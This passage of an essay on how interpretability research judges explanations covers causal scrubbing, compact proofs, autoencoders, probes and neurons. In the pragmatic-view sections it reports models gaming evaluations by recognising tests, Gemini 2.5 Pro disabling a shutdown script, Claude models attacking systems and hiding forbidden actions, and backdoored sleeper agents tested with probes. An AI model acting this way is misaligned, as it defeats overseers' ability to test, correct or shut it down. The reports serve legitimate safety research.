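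Alpaca's errors limit how often it can agree with a perfect algorithm, so 0.85 is about as good as one could expect. The two algorithms that check bounds are compatible, because one is a coarser version of the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca makes two comparisons and combines the results. They found that the alignment also held when they varied the inputs and instructions.

The rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so the search might have been able to make any algorithm fit. The last two algorithms scored poorly even though the search could adjust just as many numbers for them, which is some evidence against this. The limit to rotations is essential because practically any algorithm can be matched to a network if variables can map onto activations in any way. A learned direction may also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Even if the explanation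 is right, it covers only what Alpaca does with the result of a comparison, not how it compares two prices.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions mostly test changes that should alter the output. Researchers can also test an explanation by changing what it treats as irrelevant. In 2022 Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to do this in *Causal Scrubbing*. Their method replaces every activation with one from a randomly chosen input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then measures how well the model still performs.

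Their example is a model that reads three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two answers, and component C doesn't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7) the right answer is yes, and scrubbing might go as follows:

1. Only D's answer should matter to the output, so pick any input for which D's answer is also yes, say (8, 0, 4).
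2. On that input, A's answer is yes and B's is no. For A, pick any input whose first number is above 3, say (4, 1, 9). For B, pick any whose second number is 3 or less, say (6, 2, 5). For C, pick any input at all.
3. A should use only the first number, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers that reach A from another random input. Do the same for B, keeping the 2.
4. Calculate A, B and C from these inputs, let D combine them, and compare the model's output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

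Hardly anything of (5, 6, 7) is left except that the answer is yes. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do about as well as before, on average over many such runs. If A also depends on the third number, or D on C, the random replacements will usually make it do worse. The score is

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

where the shuffled loss is what the model gets when its outputs are paired with the wrong inputs' answers. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did no harm on average.

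Chan and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They believed that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, and that a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When they also specified how the first two heads get their result, the model recovered 88% of its performance. When they specified this for the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and when they specified both, it recovered 72%. Testing the last hypothesis meant combining activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

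The score falls as a hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. The hypothesis that the output depends in some unspecified way on the whole input would permit almost no replacements and score close to 100%. A score therefore means little unless the reader also knows how specific the hypothesis is.

The method was more revealing on induction, which is predicting that a token will be followed by the same token as last time. Researchers had a simple account of how two attention heads in successive layers do this, and many people thought it was complete. In this account, the earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the later head attends to tokens whose mark matches the current token. In a two-layer model, the account recovered only 35% of the heads' contribution to performance. Chan and colleagues raised this to 86% by letting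 the later head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding further routes for information, and treating three heads in the first layer as special cases.

Redwood Research lists several ways scrubbing can mislead. Scrubbing permits replacements only between inputs that are exactly equal under the hypothesis, which makes it awkward for a quantity such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a nearby value should work almost as well. It can't test a replacement if the dataset has no suitable input. And if two features always occur together in the data, it can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other.

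A wrong or incomplete hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing. Suppose two components each add the same random error, typically of size 1, to the output. The errors reinforce each other, so the model's average squared error is 4. If the hypothesis doesn't mention that the components are linked, scrubbing takes their values from different inputs. The errors can then partly cancel, and the average squared error falls to 2. This improvement over the original model can hide a loss from something useful that the hypothesis left out. Leaving out heads that normally worsen the model's performance, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, can have a similar effect. To expose such omissions, the researchers suggest letting an opponent add whatever details to the hypothesis would change the score most.

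### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Scrubbing replaces the unexplained parts of a model with random samples, whereas a proof has to assume the worst about them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use proofs to measure understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their idea is that anyone can prove how accurate a model is by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands the model should be able to prove nearly as much with far less calculation.

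They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the numbers it attends to. A 60 therefore gets nearly 500 times as much attention as a 55 and dominates the output.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Each strategy calculates a figure from a model's weights, and a general argument shows that the model's accuracy can't be lower. Three of them show the pattern:

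| Proof | What it relies on | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model, and the fact that the order of the numbers barely matters | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends almost only on a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

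The cubic proof saves work by checking only simple sequences. For instance, if the model is right on every sequence that ends in 30, has 50 as its maximum, and contains at most one other value, either 12 or 7, then it must also be right on (50, 12, 7, 30). The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The sub-cubic proof reduces the work further by treating all numbers well below the maximum alike and assuming that the input contains the most harmful of them.

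Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and gave weaker guarantees, but better explanations reduced this loss. The guarantee from the sub-cubic proof fell from 70.2% to 34.9% without a technique that exploits how little some parts of the calculation vary. Some of the proofs assumed that attention depends only on a number's size, which is only approximately true. Their guarantees tended to be stronger for models that fit this assumption more closely, although the proofs were equally long.

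Unlike scrubbing, the approach has a safeguard against mistaken explanations. A proof built on one can't overstate the model's accuracy, because it assumes the worst about whatever the explanation gets wrong. The mistake makes the guarantee too weak to be useful, though it remains true.

This pessimism is also the main obstacle. If a hundred errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their one-layer models. When they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the errors they had to allow for were orders of magnitude larger than the real ones, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest settling for arguments about the typical case. They also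 say that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the models.

### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and the independent researcher Louis Jaburi argue on philosophical grounds for testing more than an explanation's outputs. They distinguish two meanings of "faithfulness". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

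For the network that adds three digits, an explanation that starts with y + z gives the right output on all 1,000 inputs, but it is wrong about how the network computes the sum if the network starts with x + y. The four algorithms for Alpaca also give the same outputs through different steps. The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit measures only behavioural faithfulness, as do the other scores that Miller and colleagues found to depend on the details of the test.

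Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, and lead from cause to effect without gaps. It must also be falsifiable, meaning that a test could contradict its predictions. A neuron label such as "something to do with France" is barely falsifiable, since almost any firing could be made to fit it. The partial-sum hypothesis is easier to test, because a single output of 17 where it predicts 14 would count against it.

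A researcher can rescue almost any hypothesis from such a result by adding an exception. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt a further criterion from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is hard to vary. They score an explanation E as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. An exception that accounts for one awkward result adds more complexity than it gains in accuracy. The revised account of induction is a harder case. Its edits raised the performance recovered from 35% to 86%, but they include three heads with a rule of their own, and whether that is a fair price depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi name a clear definition of simplicity as one of the things the field still lacks. They consider compact proofs promising, and it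 is easy to see why, since the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee put simplicity and accuracy on a common footing.

Explanatory faithfulness requires the network to contain a single algorithm that an explanation can match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, but they also mention a case in which two research teams produced contradictory explanations of the same model, both apparently valid.

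### Whether anyone can afford such tests

One objection is that testing a whole explanation is feasible only for small models or narrow tasks. The number of possible swaps grows with the square of the number of inputs, so Geiger and colleagues needed a million pairs to test 1,000 sentences at a single location in BERT. The number of ways to align an algorithm with a network grows exponentially with the network's size. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because brute force, their baseline, was not feasible for longer ones.

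In a later comment on the article, Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, still calls the method's score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. But he writes that nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that he doesn't expect anyone to. His team abandoned interpretability research within months because of the poor scores. He suspects that few others adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. A researcher replied that people had used it with decent success on many tiny models, including ones that do modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well.

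Those who defend whole-explanation tests can answer part of the objection. The Alpaca study replaced the exhaustive search for an alignment with gradient descent, which allowed a method that had worked only on small, specially trained networks to be used on a general-purpose language model. Researchers can estimate interchange intervention accuracy from a sample of pairs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this measure to score hypotheses about language models. Because the tests don't need human judgement, Chan and colleagues hoped that programs could propose many explanations and keep the ones that pass.

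This reply deals with the size of the model better than with the breadth of its behaviour. Alpaca has 7 billion weights, but the explanation covers only a yes-or-no question about a price. It is also limited to prompts whose bounds were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on the rest. The researchers could also write down four candidate algorithms before they started. Nobody can do that for most of what a language model does, such as judging whether an argument is convincing, and a complete hypothesis can't be tested until someone or something has supplied it.

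How complete a hypothesis must be depends partly on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that one can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the goal. A guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a more precise explanation than monitoring or steering a model does.

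## The view that usefulness is the measure of understanding

People who hold the fifth view judge an interpretation by whether it helps them predict, detect or change a model's behaviour better than simpler methods do. They use this standard because full reverse engineering may be out of reach, and because someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model can do so with an explanation far too incomplete to pass a test of the whole model. The simpler methods, called baselines, include rewording the prompt, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and training a probe on labelled examples.

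Judging whether a method is useful depends mostly on comparing it with baselines. Suppose a feature from a sparse autoencoder picks out harmful texts with 90% accuracy. If a probe trained in a minute gets 95%, the feature is not an improvement for detecting those texts.

### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned away from the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it was disappointed by the progress so far, including its own. Autoencoders left an approximation error that showed no sign of going away. Networks often compensate for an ablation, as GPT-2 small does with its backup name movers, so causal tests don't give clear results. Models had also begun to work as agents that call tools and take many steps, so there was far more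 to explain than a single next token.

The team also thought it had fooled itself. It spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible.

Its remedy is the proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that stands in for a goal involving future models. Such a task can be about understanding. In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The team does not rule out that complete reverse engineering could work one day, but wants to judge that approach by its results on tasks as well.

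The main example for this view comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers don't want. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on in the model.

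Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proven difficult to reach, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors on such translations, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

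Lindsey's other reasons concern the models. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigating these incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, which its written reasoning may not show. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

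The usefulness of a tool depends on the alternatives, which can get worse. In 2025, Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they saw no need to examine its internals. The same investigation would be harder with a model whose reasoning could not be read.

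### Autoencoders against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares interpretability methods with ordinary ones on two tests. The detection test measures whether a method can tell that a text contains a concept, and the steering test measures whether it can make the model bring the concept into its answers. The benchmark used two small Google models that are now old, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts at each of four layers. The concepts came from automatically generated labels for these models' autoencoder features.

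Each method that needs training could use up to 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without it. Another language model wrote the examples containing the concept, for less than $0.00006 each. The detection test also included texts chosen to mislead, which might mention a bank that lends money when the concept was about river banks.

In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while a method altered it. For a direction d, the alteration was

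x′ = x + αd

where α sets how hard to push. A push that is too weak does nothing, and one that is too strong turns the answer into nonsense. A language model therefore gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any of the three is 0, so a method can't win by making the model talk about nothing but the concept:

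| Answer when steering towards "Golden Gate Bridge" | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that never mentions the bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fluent praise of the bridge that ignores the question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Good answer with a passing mention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Good answer built around the bridge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Wu and colleagues chose the best α on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any other method, and finetuning (further training on the examples) came second. A difference of means was among the best methods for detection, and it did better than autoencoder features at both detection and steering. A direction trained to detect and steer at the same time came close to finetuning and prompting, so directions in general did not fail.

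The result counts against a feature and its label taken together. If the label is wrong, pushing along the feature won't produce the labelled concept, even if the feature is real. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by using supervision to select and label features. Autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. But the main attraction of autoencoders was that they didn't need labelled data, and for a concept someone can already name, AxBench's 144 examples cost less than a cent. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering may not require features to be very sparse, although sparsity was supposed to make them interpretable.

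Autoencoders might still be better for detection when labelled data are poor. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets by comparing probes that read autoencoder features with probes that read raw activations. The tests used too few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test texts that differed from the training texts. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have had an advantage, because it has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the data.

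With so many datasets, some methods will do best on a few by luck, and a user can't know in advance which. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether someone who picks the most promising method for each dataset does better when autoencoder probes are among the options. They found no consistent improvement. Nanda's team had predicted that these probes would perform better on unfamiliar texts, but Google DeepMind now says this was mostly false.

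In 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reached a milder conclusion from work on classifiers for text about biological weapons. They found that features had advantages in a few situations but made the classifier much more complicated, and that raw activations were a strong baseline. Nanda has since told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple and boring but effective.

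His team still uses autoencoders to find things nobody has thought to look for. For example, researchers have used them to find features that represent whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. When researchers artificially activated these features, the model would make up facts about people it didn't know, or decline to answer simple questions about people it did.

### Neurons as ready-made tools

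Like autoencoders, neurons can be used without labelled examples, but they also need no training. Shone and Dunlap tested whether the neurons they had found readable were also useful for detecting something or steering towards it. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words their output vectors promoted.

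The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also steered the model by adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, which worked about as well as trained methods. By the pragmatic standard, neurons are therefore a good choice when there are no labels, but not usually the best detector when labels are available.

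An auditor who suspects tampering may have no labels, because they don't know what unwanted behaviour to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. They tested models with known flaws. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. Others behaved badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad example, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and the researchers could build methods that found them from the weights. They also found that finetuning tends to reuse neurons' existing functions, which helps explain why descriptions of the original neurons remain informative.

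They applied the same comparison to "unlearning", which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the effect generalised, it seemed to work like a backdoor, with certain inputs switching the model's behaviour. The usual test of success is whether the model gets fewer questions on the subject right, and a company that relied on that test would think the knowledge was gone.

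### When a tool works for a reason its user has misread

The accuracy score for unlearning measures usefulness, and it misleads anyone who assumes that a model lacks knowledge because it answers incorrectly. The main objection to the pragmatic view is that interpretability tools can mislead in the same way. A tool may work for reasons its user has misunderstood, then fail on inputs where those reasons no longer apply. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, success at detection is evidence of association and can't support a claim about the effects of an intervention.

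Pragmatists recognise that a tool can do well on a proxy task and still fail at its real purpose. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score highly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic programme but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it may drift from the goal. To guard against this, pragmatists test tools on held-out tasks that differ from those used to develop them. Such tests showed them that autoencoder probes don't generalise better, even though the features looked meaningful.

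A recent experiment with backdoored models shows how far the reply applies. Anthropic had reported that simple probes can catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether pushing against the probe's direction switches the backdoor off, as it should if that direction represents the model's readiness to misbehave. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

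The held-out task revealed the mistake, as pragmatists would expect, but it had to be a new kind of task. Giving the detector more prompts to classify could have confirmed that it works without revealing that the direction is useless for control. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a user who relied on those benchmarks might have thought harmful steering was safe. Held-out tasks reveal the failures that someone has thought to test for, and explaining why the tool works is one way to learn what to test.

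Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case for the pragmatists, because there is no known answer to check the result against. The 8% figure is informative only if subtracting the direction stopped the model from representing its situation as a test. If the subtraction also weakened something else, such as the model's tendency to avoid harm, the figure is little evidence of how the unaltered model behaves in real use. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also mentions that many steering vectors stop the model from talking about tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the model's silence about tests doesn't show what a vector has changed. The result was useful because it exposed a test that no longer measured what it should, but the meaning of the 8% figure depends on an interpretation that usefulness alone can't confirm.

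Tools that translate activations into text raise the same problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Even so, the descriptions helped auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Automated auditors that used the descriptions also beat baselines at investigating a model that had been deliberately misaligned.

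The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model can describe thoughts the other model never had. It recommends committing either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. That seems too strict, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and a description can be a useful lead even if it needs confirmation. It would be a mistake to treat an unconfirmed description as a record of what the model thought.

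### What remains of understanding

The pragmatic view gives up the requirement that an explanation be complete or match the network's own steps. It doesn't depend on whether neurons or directions are the natural units, or even require looking inside the network, as the Gemini investigation shows. The explanation "The model is confused by two conflicting instructions" identifies no component or algorithm, but it predicted what would happen if the conflict were removed, and that prediction could have failed.

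The view keeps that risk of failure. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task for understanding if the prediction concerns behaviour. It considers "this feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent tests" weaker evidence than "steering with this vector increases blackmail". The criterion is close to Lazebnik's, that understanding a system means being able to fix it, but it also requires that simpler methods could not have fixed the system as well.

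Pragmatists disagree about when to bring in the task. Nanda's team recommends exploring for a period fixed in advance, ideally two weeks for its own projects, and dropping a project if no task emerges. Lindsey's team explores more freely and finds tasks useful mainly as a final check. A strict deadline could exclude research whose use nobody can foresee. Google DeepMind answers that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps that people can test, but the field's history offers mixed support for this. The team thinks it learned little from its first six months of autoencoder research and far more from later work on tasks that people could test. However, Shone and Dunlap's auditing methods depend on reading what a neuron adds to the residual stream, an idea from basic research on what MLP layers do.

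## Neurons or directions: the evidence that compares them

Shone and Dunlap built auditing tools from neurons, while directions were among the best tools for detection in AxBench, so success at tasks doesn't show which is the better unit. The dispute is about whether a model's neurons divide its computation at least as well as learned directions do. Almost any model has some readable neurons and some readable directions, so single examples are weak evidence for either side. Better evidence comes from studies that test both kinds of unit in the same way, and from attempts to show that one side's preferred units fail.

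### Rotating the axes

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied networks that recognise images, and compared neurons with a simple control, random directions. They picked out the test images that most strongly activated each neuron, and those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The images for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons, both in this network and in AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

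Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a score. They used a large collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly down to the pixel. For each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they marked the places in the images where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared these places with the labelled regions for each concept:

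score = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, and the layer's total was the number of different concepts with a detector. Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, similar to the 45-degree rotation of "French" and "legal" in the two-neuron example. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, because a network that first undoes it gives exactly the same outputs as before. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that the full rotation also caused a significant drop in two versions of AlexNet.

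Both results can be true because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images that activated each direction most strongly. Like the top sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues read in BERT, these images can resemble one another even if the direction means nothing. A random direction whose top ten images are all dogs still scores low on Bau and colleagues' measure if it misses most other dogs, or if its other strong activations fall on wheels and windows. Szegedy and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't explain what happens on other inputs.

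The rotation control shows that neuron axes are special, but it requires little overlap for a unit to count as a concept detector. If a unit's marked places and a concept's regions cover the same total area, a score of 0.04 requires only about 8% of the unit's places to fall on the concept. Many of the detectors may therefore have responded to many other things too. The directions that researchers use are also learned, so they could be better than neurons even if random directions are much worse.

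### Circuits made of neurons and of features

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with the features of published sparse autoencoders in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject in four kinds of sentence. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", and "The secretary near the cars" with "has". They looked for the smallest set of neurons or features that accounts for the logit difference between the two verbs.

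The model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and patching them one at a time would be slow. Arora and colleagues therefore estimated each unit's effect from its slope, which is how fast the logit difference changes as the unit's activation changes:

estimated effect = (activation on this sentence − activation on the paired sentence) × slope

A neuron with activations of 5 and 1 and a slope of 0.2 has an estimated effect of 0.8, the difference in activation multiplied by the slope. The slope can vary between the two activations, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points between them. A newer method, RelP, holds the model's nonlinear parts at the values they take on the current sentence and calculates the slope only once. Arora and colleagues selected the units with the largest estimated effects on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs.

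They tested each circuit with mean ablation. Ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the logit difference, and ablating the circuit should remove it. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, and autoencoder features needed circuits of about the same size. With integrated gradients, features had needed somewhat fewer units than neurons. RelP helped the neurons more than the features, so the tie depends on the selection method, and a better method for features might break it. However, the comparison favored the autoencoders in one respect, because a circuit of features could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit.

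Neurons looked much worse in earlier work on circuits because researchers treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, that vector has 4,096 entries and one neuron can change nearly all of them, so a change in a single activation can look like a change in thousands of units. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, with a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. This comparison resembles the rotation control because the architecture gives special axes to the activations but not to the outputs.

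A small circuit can still be hard to read. When the chat version of the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had sizeable effects. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing "Texas", for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

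These are strong results for single neurons, but they leave 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit without an identified role. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Isolating one variable

The *MIB* benchmark measures how well different units isolate a single variable. One of its variables is the continent of a city. If certain units isolate it, copying their values from a prompt about Paris into a prompt about Tokyo should make the model place Tokyo in Europe, but shouldn't change the country or language it gives for Tokyo. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected answer.

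Distributed alignment search learned directions from examples of such swaps. For autoencoder features and for the raw coordinates of the activation vector, a program used the same kind of examples to learn which ones to swap. As a baseline, the benchmark also swapped the whole vector. These are some of the scores, averaged over layers:

| Variable and model | Learned directions | Raw coordinates | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
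|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Position of the right answer to a science question, Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer to a question about colour, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Whether to carry a 1 in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The directions learned by distributed alignment search had an advantage, because only that method could shape its units to fit the variable. Autoencoder features did no better than raw coordinates, which is stronger evidence against autoencoders because both had the same help with selection and the features required a great deal of extra training.

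*MIB* describes this as a result about neurons, but it uses that word for any coordinate of a hidden vector. In most of the tests these were coordinates of the residual stream, where the architecture favours no set of axes, so the argument for neurons gives no reason to expect them to be meaningful. MLP neurons might have done much better, given the gap that Arora and colleagues found between activations and outputs. But the residual stream also contains what attention heads add to it, so the MLP neurons alone can't show everything a model has recorded about Tokyo at some layer. Learned directions are the better tool for that.

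Straight directions may also fail to capture some variables. Every method did poorly on the carried 1, and the benchmark's creators suggest that the model may store it nonlinearly or not have such a variable at all. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions did substantially better on this part of the benchmark. However, a more flexible method can also more easily match a variable that the model doesn't use.

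### Neuron descriptions under intervention

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL in the OpenAI project. These descriptions were in the top 0.6% by simulation score. On average, only 64% of the test sentences that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron fitted the description. For example, one neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on Wednesday in one sentence but not on Thursday in another, and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

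The descriptions' high scores were each based on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001" but fires only on "2000". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random passages will include such a passage only about 0.5% of the time, so the mistake will almost never lower the score.

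Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses for a concept. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If the neurons described as responding to locations encode the country, replacing their values with those from a prompt about another country should change the answer to that country's capital. On most tasks, the neurons with the best descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Only the neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better.

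When Huang and colleagues chose neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept, the swaps worked far better. In the first layer, 20% of the neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The neurons therefore carried the information, and the descriptions had identified the wrong ones. But 20% of the layer is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed what the model did.

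These results concern a 2019 model and descriptions from 2023, and newer work has superseded part of them. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that can change the answer on its own, and the descriptions by Tigges and colleagues did well in simulation. But simulation mainly checks whether a description predicts when a neuron fires. A description could pass that test and still be wrong about what the model uses the neuron for, an error the swaps would reveal.

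### Features that change with the size of the autoencoder

People can often interpret learned features, by contrast, but which features an autoencoder learns depends on how many the researcher asks for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders converge on one complete list of indivisible features. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and also used two for Gemma 2 2B.

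Leask and colleagues took features from a larger autoencoder and added them one at a time to a smaller one. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. The reconstruction got worse when the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, because it was then included twice. They found features of both kinds, so the smaller autoencoder's set of features was incomplete.

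Larger lists had a different problem. Some of their features each resembled several features of a smaller autoencoder. The sparsity penalty can favour such combinations, as in the earlier example of a feature for "French legal text", and the general features can then vanish. With three colours and three shapes, for instance, a larger autoencoder may replace the six features with nine for the combinations, such as "blue square", and have none for "blue". To check whether real features were such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

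Leask and colleagues conclude that training ever larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce a definitive list of features, and advise choosing the size that suits the task. By contrast, everyone who studies a given model gets the same neurons, but those neurons aren't necessarily indivisible. Cammarata's small vision network had a general car neuron, while his large network had several more specific ones, which closely resembles feature splitting. But Cammarata compared two different networks, whereas Leask and colleagues got different features from the same one. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes another kind of unit, on the grounds that a unit should explain a model's activity accurately and stay clear when the text changes, and that neither neurons nor learned features do both.

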